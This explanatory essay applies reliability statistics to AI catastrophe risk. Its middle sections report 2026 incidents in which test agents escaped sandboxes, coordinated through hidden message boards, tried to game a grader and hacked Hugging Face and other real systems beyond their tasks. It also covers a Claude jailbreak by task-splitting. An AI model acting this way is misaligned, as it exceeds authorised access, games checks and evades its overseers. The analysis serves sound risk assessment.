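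Coxon and Hubinger, who fear future systems far more than current ones, hold a view close to the one in the last row. They would have expected these four years to be roughly this quiet. Sceptics may fairly object that this view has not yet been tested. The clean record cannot count in its favour, because the sceptics expected the same thing.

### What engineers learned about testing software

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. A standard often quoted for critical civil aircraft systems allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that complex software meets such a standard. They took the best possible test result, in which a program runs for a time t₀ without failing, and calculated the chance that it runs for a further time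 t without failing.

For an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate, they found that the chance is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To conclude that it has an even chance of running for another billion hours, testers would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing, which would take about 114,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut that to about 114 years.

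For chatbots, the same formula gives a 4/7 chance that four clean years will be followed by three more, which leaves a 43% chance of a catastrophe within three years. That isn't a reasonable estimate, because the formula assumes complete ignorance about what it takes to kill many people, and nobody is that ignorant. But it does show how little reassurance the four years provide, so anyone whose estimate is far below 43% must be relying mostly on other knowledge.

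Littlewood and Strigini said the same of software. An observer who can test a program for only a thousand hours, but wants an even chance that it will last a million, essentially has to believe from the start that it will. They accepted that a strong prior belief could be justified, but only if it had a scientific basis. In the AI dispute, the arguments of Richards and colleagues about missing capabilities could provide one. If those arguments are right, they justify far more confidence than four quiet years do. But they would not apply to new systems that acquired those capabilities, and the quiet years could not take their place.

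Other evidence about software helped less than Littlewood and Strigini had hoped. They considered good development methods, formal proofs and independently written programs that back one another up. Combining this evidence with testing justified more confidence, but still much less than the standards required.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), an article in a newsletter for safety engineers. They thought their basic message still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but doubts about the simulation's accuracy then mattered more than the test's length. Some readers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate. They had never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Others had argued that since nobody could demonstrate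 such high reliability, regulators were right to certify systems without a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed, and thought a calculation was useful if it revealed weak grounds for confidence.

Their argument gives people concerned about AI risk no evidence of danger, because a program that nobody can prove safe may still be safe. Many of the aircraft systems they had in mind have worked very well.

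### Where the assumptions fail

The rule of three and the simple Bayesian calculation both assume that someone notices harm when it happens, that the trials are independent, that the rate is constant, and that the system does not change.

People would notice a mass-casualty event, although they might not discover that an AI system had helped cause it. The assumption that harm would be noticed is therefore fairly safe for catastrophes but much less safe for ordinary injuries, as the gaps in the incident databases showed.

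A million conversations with a model are not a million independent tests, because every copy of the model has the same weaknesses. Using models from different companies may not solve this. Littlewood and Strigini described experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed together more often than independent programs would have, partly because the teams made similar mistakes and partly because some inputs are hard for any program. Chatbots from several companies could likewise share a weakness that nobody has yet found or tried to exploit.

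The rate has probably not been constant either. Companies have added safeguards, which should lower it, but they have also given models access to networks and let them act as agents. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability is always specific to a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another. The record from four years in which models mostly answered questions may be a poor guide to what happens when the same kind of model can run commands on a company's servers.

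The assumption that the system stays unchanged fails most clearly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into a single index of language model capability. GPT-4 led that index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for nearly as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the middle of 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

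Seven weeks without a catastrophe give an upper bound of

3 / (7/52) ≈ 22 events a year,

which is useless. A model stays in use after it loses the lead, so its own record does get longer, but by then it is no longer the model that worries people most.

An assessor who wants more than seven weeks of evidence has to use the records of earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini thought this legitimate only when the old and new products are very similar, and no one had a convincing way to measure similarity between programs. They were also wary of small changes, because a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount. The only way they saw to rule that out was to run the repaired program for a long time.

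Littlewood and Strigini noted that American telephone switches had reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. AT&T, which ran the long-distance network, traced the outage to a fault in a recent software update, so the earlier record had been built up with different software.

The sceptics do have a reply. The Decoder points out that the steps between leading models have become smaller as well as more frequent, which makes each model more like the one before. Someone could therefore treat the last 17 leaders as 17 products of one process, none of which caused a catastrophe. Littlewood and Strigini gave a formula for this case too. After *n* successes in *n* trials, an observer who starts from ignorance should expect the next one to succeed with probability

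(n + 1) / (n + 2) = 18/19 ≈ 95%.

That leaves about a 5% chance that the next leading model ends the run, with another model due in roughly seven weeks. The formula also works only if every model has the same chance of being safe. Small steps can add up to a large change. On Epoch AI's index, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released 17 months later, scores 161. If the danger starts at some level of capability, a long run of weaker models doesn't show where that level is.

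### When a clean record is strong evidence

Clean records are still strong evidence when exposure is large and there was good reason to expect harm by now. Robotaxis meet both conditions, because their exposure is large and the human crash rate gives the number of crashes to expect.

Waymo reports that its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, nearly five times the 56.7 million miles that Kusano and colleagues analysed. By the company's count, they had 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. That implies about three crashes where about 58 were expected, a gap far too large to be due to luck.

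Waymo had no such crash in three of its cities, and its website gives a reduction of 100% for each. The rule of three, however, puts quite different upper limits on the crash rates in those cities.

| City | Driverless miles | Upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Chance of a clean record at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 | Below 1 in 10,000 |
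| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 | About 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 | About 15% |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that the cars are in fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The Austin record only just passes the test. In Atlanta, cars that were no safer than human drivers would have had a clean record about one time in seven.

These are Waymo's own figures, but the crash reports behind them are mandatory and outsiders can download the data. Waymo takes its crash rates for human drivers from police records in the same areas and adjusts them for where its cars drive. The comparison leaves out motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

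Even this record does not settle the question about deaths. Waymo gives no separate count of fatal crashes because it has not yet driven enough miles to detect a difference from human drivers. It says it drives over 4 million miles a week, so it should have passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million in July, but that distance would be enough only if nobody had died.

Waymo's figures also combine many versions of its software, because dividing the miles between versions would weaken the statistics. The totals therefore describe an average of old and new software. The company uses separate tests and a formal safety argument to decide whether a new version is ready for the road.

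For catastrophes there is no human crash rate to compare with, but a dated warning can serve the same purpose. In November 2014, in a comment briefly posted on Edge.org, Elon Musk wrote that the risk of something seriously dangerous happening was within five years, or ten at most. He said he didn't mean narrow AI, which is built for a single task. Ten years later, no catastrophe had happened. "Seriously dangerous" is vague, but suppose a reader took him to mean an 80% chance of a catastrophe by November 2024. On that reading, a clean decade had only a 20% chance, and a reader who began with even odds between Musk and a sceptic should have ended at about 83:17 in favour of the sceptic.

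That result counts against Musk's timetable and the reasoning behind it, but not against someone who always expected the danger around 2030. A person who moves the date each time it passes is making a series of forecasts, and sceptics are entitled to score them together. Someone who gives each new generation of models an even chance of causing disaster is giving a one-in-eight chance to three generations in a row passing without one. Coxon's warning that things could be out of control by the end of 2027 is harder to score because it has a date but no probability. How much a quiet 2027 would count against it depends on how likely he thought that outcome was, and people may not agree on that.

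## Reading incidents that injured nobody

Engineers in dangerous industries judge risk by studying near misses as well as accidents. Near misses are more common and show which defences fail. The meaning of a clean record depends on whether nothing ever went wrong or things often went wrong but stopped short of harm. The best-documented near misses for AI come from the summer of 2026, when agents under test at several organisations broke into real computer systems, or tried to, without injuring anyone as far as anyone knows.

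### How engineers score a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has scored near misses since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Its analysts take the faults that nuclear plants report and estimate how close each one came to damaging a reactor's core.

One of the most serious incidents happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, and the analysts scored it afterwards. A relief valve, which opens to let out excess pressure, stuck open, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. After about 20 minutes the operators realised what had happened and closed a backup valve, and the core was not damaged.

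To score such an event, an analyst first gives whatever failed a failure probability of 1. Next come the barriers that still stood between the stuck valve and a damaged core. At Davis-Besse these included the operators, who could close the backup valve, and the pumps, which could replace the lost water. Each barrier gets its usual failure rate even if it worked on the day, because it might not work next time. Multiplying the rates along each path to core damage, then adding up the paths, gives the conditional probability of damage. For Davis-Besse the NRC put it at about 7%. With invented inputs, a one-in-five chance that the operators leave the valve open and a one-in-three chance that the core then runs short of water would give a similar figure:

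1/5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.07.

The NRC counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. Eighteen months after the Davis-Besse event, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators took more than two hours to close the backup valve, and part of the core melted. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had warned colleagues about the Davis-Besse event, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island's operators.

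Without a method like this, people tend to take near misses as good news. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge a manager who had launched an unmanned space mission without looking into a possible design problem. In one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third the problem appeared but a lucky alignment with the sun saved the mission. People rated the lucky manager much more like the successful one than the one who failed, although all three had made the same decisions. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive an imaginary Mars rover through a storm. Those who knew that earlier drives had survived such storms were more willing to go, even though everyone had the same figure for the chance of damage.

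A near miss is also not always proof that disaster is close, although Futrelle's comparison with cockroaches suggests that it is. The NRC's score depends on how many barriers were left and how good they were, so it can be low as well as high.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a test of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have cut them off from the internet and from one another. To measure the models' full ability, it left out several safeguards that its public products have.

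METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the main independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the intended method cannot work on 30% to 40% of the programs.

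The trouble had begun earlier, in training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to 12 May, when an agent left a note in a shared internal service asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began to reply. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity crashed the shared service. Security staff repaired it, which also wiped the messages, but the people leading the response did not understand what the messages meant. Tests resumed on 7 July.

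By 8 July agents had found another way to leave messages. Over the next five days about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could have produced the right answer to any task. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym, and expected an automated grader to fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version made no such check, but the agents spent days trying to get past one. A few agents assigned work to hundreds of others, and some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the rest.

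On 10 July an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face already exposed on the public internet. The next day agents used these and flaws Hugging Face did not know about to start running commands on its servers. About 700 agents joined in, most of them looking for information about how the grader worked. They ran code on 41 production servers, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of part of the system.

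Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents had broken in until 20 July, after agents had also taken over one of its research clusters and triggered an alert.

Many of the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the test. A few refused to take part. Between three and six considered telling a human, but none tried to.

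These findings have limits. OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could remove confidential details from the report, though METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

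### Counting the barriers that were left

This was a real break-in for Hugging Face and a near miss only in terms of physical harm. An assessor using the NRC's method would therefore ask what else would have had to go wrong for someone to be injured.

Several barriers had already failed: the sandbox, the separation between agents, the task's instructions and the staff's response to alerts. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The failures had a common cause, so multiplying separate failure rates is misleading. Agents used the same internal service to exchange messages, reach the internet and attack OpenAI's own network.

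Luck helped limit the damage. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators. METR does not know why. Under the NRC's method, this would earn no credit, because nobody can rely on it happening again. Hugging Face's own defences deserve some credit, since the company cut off the remaining agents on 13 July, two days into the attack.

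The agents' aims also mattered. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". One agent had a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's servers. It chose not to on ethical grounds, but kept using its stolen access. Another vetoed a plan to use email credentials from a hacked sandbox to ask a dataset's owner for access, because it judged this to be social engineering. Such restraint can prevent harm, but nobody knows how often it fails. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

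An injury would have required at least three more things. The agents would have had to reach a system that people's safety depends on, such as a hospital's. They would have had to disrupt it, and the people running it would have had to fail to step in. If each of these had a one-in-ten chance, the conditional probability of injury would be

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,

which is the NRC's threshold for a significant precursor. If each had a one-in-a-hundred chance, the answer would be one in a million, the least that the NRC counts as a precursor at all. Nobody has the data to choose between these guesses. The NRC can put numbers on its barriers because it has decades of records on pumps, valves and operators.

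### The other cases of that summer

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents across six test runs. In each, Claude had to find a flag in a fictional company's network. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside test provider had left the connection open.

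The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident with AI agents between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had given the agents open internet access on purpose and disabled some safety filters. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that one agent targeted the human maintainer of a software project. The article also reports that AISI called the sequence its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

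| Case | What the agents did | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Broke into a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Nothing known: the agents carried on after recognising that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5, one run | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems and exposed a security company's credentials | The public registry removed the package after about an hour |
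| Anthropic's internal research model, one run | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| AISI's tests, ten runs, mostly of Mythos 5 | Took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them in Mythos 5's runs | The attempts failed, and the maintainer rejected the agent's code |

### Why the two rates cannot be pooled

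Anthropic found its three incidents in a review of 141,006 runs, a rate of about 2.1 per 100,000. With so few incidents, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000. Counting the six runs involved in those incidents instead gives 4.3 per 100,000, with an interval from 1.6 to 9.3. That interval is too narrow because four of the six runs repeated the same flawed test, so they weren't independent.

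At AISI, 10 of 122 runs (8.2%, with an interval of roughly 4% to 15%) included an unsanctioned action, about 1,900 times Anthropic's rate per run. Pooling the two sets would give a rate of 0.011% (16 of 141,128 runs), which isn't accurate for either set.

Part of the gap comes from what each organisation counted. AISI included any action outside the test's intended scope, while Anthropic included only unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. In the technical paper that Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes, AISI states that its agents' attempts were unsuccessful. By Anthropic's standard, then, AISI apparently had no incidents in 122 runs, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of

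3/122 ≈ 2.5%.

Anthropic's rate is far below that, so the two results are compatible.

The runs also differed. Anthropic included every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, across many kinds of test. AISI's 122 runs were attempts at two challenges with internet access open by design. A run in which the model finds its flag quickly adds to the denominator without testing much, because the model has no reason to look elsewhere. In five of Anthropic's six runs, Claude had failed or struggled to reach its fictional target. The most useful denominator, which Anthropic has not given, would be the number of runs in which a model had both a path to real systems and a reason to take it.

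OpenAI's figures suggest that the reason matters a great deal. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore

(93/198) / (7/700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as any other.

The share of agents that joined the July attack also depends heavily on which agents are counted as exposed. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were a few per cent at most. But METR identified 533 agents that were already active on the message board when the attack began, and over 90% of those joined it. A low rate per agent is not very reassuring if agents recruit one another. For the same reason, an assessor should treat the 700 as closer to one event than to 700 independent ones.

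### Bad set-ups or persistent models

One explanation of these incidents is that people built bad tests with weak security, and the models did more or less what the tests required. TechCentral.ie took this view of the July break-in. Anthropic takes a milder version of it for its own cases, calling them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a model during a test). The rival explanation is that models keep working on a task past the limits people set, and a faulty test only gives them the opportunity to do so.

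Anthropic's cases fit the first explanation fairly well, because Claude had false information about the internet connection and no limits on where to look for the flag. AISI's tests had a similar gap. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute listed five possible contributing factors, one of which was that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online.

Some of what the models did is harder to blame on the set-up. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model eventually recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package would be wrong on the real internet. It then reasoned its way back to believing that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. It had also tried to obtain money for a phone number so that it could open the account it needed. Anthropic accepts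 that this fell short of how it wants Claude to behave.

The July attack fits the first explanation less well. The instructions named the one weakness that the agents could use. The agents identified Hugging Face as off limits, and they needed previously unknown flaws to get there. They had also re-established their message board within days of OpenAI's repairs. But saying that they had aims of their own would go too far. METR's analysis of 100 agents that joined at the peak found that 97 sought access to the grader or information about it. Coxon is right that nobody told the agents to hack anything, but they were trying to pass a test that people had set them.

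Two comparisons help to separate the explanations. In one, OpenAI kept the task but changed the set-up, adding the instructions and harness from its public products. In these preliminary experiments, the rate at which models compromised outside infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold, which strongly supports blaming the set-up. Even so, a 100-fold drop in July would have left about seven of the 700 attackers, and only one agent was needed to find the credentials that the others used.

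AISI tested several models on the same two challenges, which comes close to a controlled comparison between models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. This suggests that the models differ, unless Mythos 5 also accounted for most of the runs.

OpenAI's review of its own training suggests how such a difference could arise. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score, and training then reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI found that probing of this kind became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. The set-up was faulty here too, but repairing one sandbox does not remove a habit that the model has learned in training and takes into other settings.

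If bad set-ups are the main cause, incidents should become rare once companies seal their tests, write clearer instructions and keep their safeguards on. Any incidents that remain should occur mostly in security testing, where people ask models to attack things. If persistence is the main cause, incidents should recur in new ways after each fix, become more likely the longer agents work, and appear in ordinary work whenever a task is very hard or impossible.

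Later events give some support to both explanations. On 19 July agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. AISI's incident began four days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and the models being tested included some from other developers. By mid-November the AI Incident Database had added an entry on the agent that tried to exploit Epoch AI's website. All of these happened during tests, as the first explanation predicts. But The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents, including some in which agents acted against their users' intentions or faked results. That record looks more like persistence.

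If few incidents are reported over the next year, that would be hard to interpret. OpenAI is both sealing its sandboxes and training its models to stop when a task is broken, so we should expect fewer incidents whether the cause was weak sandboxes or models that kept going. The known cases also probably over-represent tests, because companies keep full transcripts of tests and went back to search them after July. The two companies that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed that Claude had broken into their systems.

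## Testing capability and tracing the path to harm

The near misses of summer 2026 all involved computer networks, so they are poor evidence about other dangers, such as someone building a biological weapon with an AI system's help. For those, assessors rely on capability tests, which can reveal a danger before anybody gets hurt. But a high score on a virology exam does not show that a model has caused any harm.

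### From a score to an injury

A capability leads to an injury only if several other conditions are met. The table lists these conditions and the kind of study that can measure each.

| Link | What has to be true | Studies that measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can do the harmful step, or explain it correctly | Written tests and simulated attacks |
| Access | Someone with a motive, or an agent acting on its own, can use that ability | Attempts to get past safeguards, reports of misuse, investigations of incidents |
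| Bottleneck | The attacker could not have managed the step as well without AI | Trials that compare people who have AI with people who do not |
| Physical steps | The work that remains outside the computer succeeds | Laboratory trials, for some steps; histories of past attacks |
| Defences | Nobody stops the attack or limits the injuries in time | Tests against active defenders, records of real attacks |

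The bottleneck is easy to overlook, because a model can be excellent at a step and still make hardly any difference. Suppose an attack needs a written plan and skilled laboratory work. An amateur with an internet connection has an 80% chance of getting the plan right and a 5% chance of managing the laboratory work, so the chance of both is

0.80 × 0.05 = 4%.

A model that makes the plan perfect raises the overall chance of success only to 5%, while one that leaves the plan unchanged but raises the chance of success in the laboratory to 20% raises the overall chance to 16%. Researchers call this kind of improvement *uplift*, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise use.

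Nobody has measured the whole path to harm for a biological weapon, and running the full experiment would be unethical. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the institute's research on AI and biotechnology, describes getting information out of a model as one small step. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. She says the risk is so hard to test from end to end that researchers depend on snapshots of parts of the path.

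Guerra's team tested several open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and found them nearly as capable as the leading closed models at the time. Removing the safeguards that make the open-weight models refuse dangerous questions was cheap and easy. Refusals may deter a casual user, but an assessor should not count on them to stop a determined user.

### Biology on paper

Much of the recent alarm among biosecurity specialists came from written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialties. Until then, as METR (2026) points out, companies could cite their models' below-expert scores as evidence that the models weren't dangerous. They can't do that once a model outscores the experts, but a high score doesn't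 show that the model would help anyone do harm.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could use this knowledge. The study gave 57 novices a range of difficult biology questions and computer-based tasks, with access to either the internet alone or the internet and several leading models. Their answers were 4.16 times as accurate with the models (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

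That last comparison is weaker than it sounds because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. Ten people did all the multiple-choice and short written tests, and a few participants came across some of the questions online. Even so, a fourfold difference is probably too large for these flaws to explain.

The novices also failed to use much of the models' capability. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports virology test scores of 22% for experts, 28% for novices with models, and 55% to 61% for the latest models on their own. Part of that gap is due to the newer models, but Zhang and colleagues found that models often did better alone than when novices used them.

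### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest experiment so far on whether this help carries over to practical work. Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes.

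Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory and a set of goals, but no instructions on how to reach them. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

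The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

This result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, some experts in biosecurity or virology and the rest forecasters with good track records. The median predictions were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the group with models. The virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate predictions.

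The trial rules out a success rate near the 27% they predicted. If that had been the true rate for novices with models, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The 95% interval around the observed rate runs from about 1% to 13%.

It rules out much less about uplift. The ratio between the two groups' success rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut success to a quarter or more than doubled it. The forecasters' two medians imply a ratio of

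27 / 12 = 2.25,

which lies inside that interval. They were clearly wrong about how hard the work would be, but the main result cannot show that they were wrong about how much models help. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models multiplied success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, although they estimated an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It still makes a very large uplift on such tasks unlikely.

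The clearest sign of help was in growing cells, where 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. People with models succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. This is consistent with mid-2025 models helping people start and get further, but not helping many more of them finish.

A sceptic can fairly cite the trial against treating exam scores as a measure of danger. The written study used largely the same generation of models and found a fourfold gain, so the difference lies mainly in the tasks and how people coped with them. But the trial did not test whether participants could buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate exercises. Its results also don't cover trained biologists, who need less help to become dangerous. In a planning exercise that Anthropic ran for Claude Mythos Preview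 in 2026, biologists with PhDs wrote better plans with the model than with the internet alone, though none of the plans was fully workable. METR thinks trials with teams of experts are essential, but much harder to run.

### What held the novices back

Better models may not help novices much if they failed because they lacked manual skill, but could help a great deal if they failed because the models gave bad advice. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Hindustan Times that making a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. Many experts had expected the main barrier to be tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain only by practice.

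Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for the cause in the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. They worked for SecureBio, the non-profit behind the virology test, and RAND. On the DNA task, 60 people in the group with models had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, which made the practical work look like the obstacle. But many had ordered several items and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people went to the bench with a plan that could have worked. Their success rate was

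12 / 29 ≈ 41%,

about twice the 21% that the original count implied. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That is probably too generous, because the people who chose correctly may have been more careful in other ways too. It also concerns only one of the three core tasks.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. Better advice should help someone working in the laboratory, but nobody has shown how much. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Their argument is informed opinion, based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience rather than a trial. One result from Hong and colleagues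 supports them. Experts had expected growing cells to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the novices without models managed it.

A repeat of the trial with current models would do the most to settle this, but by mid-November 2026 nobody appeared to have published one. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. In METR's account, one of the people who ran the trial proposes repeating it every six months. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected a repeat in 2026 to find a success rate of about 7% with models, though they had misjudged the first trial badly. After seeing the first trial's result, most of them lowered their forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak or left them unchanged.

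A novice who completed every task would still face defences. RAND (2026) proposes nine, including screening customers who order biological materials, monitoring how people use models, and responding faster to outbreaks. It considers existing safeguards fragmented and expects some of the new ones to take years to build. Being unable to buy materials may stop a lone amateur but probably would not stop a state programme.

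### Attacks on a simulated network

A test of hacking is much closer to the real act, because both take place on computers. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a complete takeover requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours, by AISI's estimate. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

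Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, and six are compatible with a rate of 26% to 88%, so the newer version's apparent improvement could be luck. The completions still matter because no earlier model had succeeded at all, and an attacker can usually try again.

AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, is closer to physical harm because it includes operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office network and never reached those systems. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

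Both ranges are easier to attack than a real target because the model starts with access to the network, no defenders respond, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The Hugging Face intrusion is partial evidence that other models can do more, although exposed login credentials made that intrusion easier.

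Sceptics have accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos can do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) sets out one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 does about as well on a range of cyber tests. This implies that two companies have reached the same level, which is a good reason to doubt that Mythos is unique, but not that it is dangerous.

The path from a successful attack to an injury also differs greatly between biology and cyber. In biology, making the agent is the hard part to test, and once someone releases it, people may fall ill without any further action by the attacker. In cyber, tests cover the attack quite well but leave out the barriers that still stood between the Hugging Face intrusion and an injury. When a model completes a cyber range, that is therefore stronger evidence that it could cause a serious break-in than that it could cause a death.

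### Documented use by criminals and states

Cases of real misuse test several links in the path to harm at once, because the attackers had motives and the victims had defences. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by breaking the work into innocent-looking pieces and posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences.

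Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work in the attacks, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. The attackers broke into a few of their targets. They had to check Claude's results because it reported login details that did not work and presented public information as secret.

The case shows that access was possible and that some defences failed, but it is less informative about the bottleneck. A capable state group could have attacked the same organisations without AI, so AI may mostly have increased the group's speed and the number of targets it could attack at once. Several security researchers also complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for anyone to check the account.

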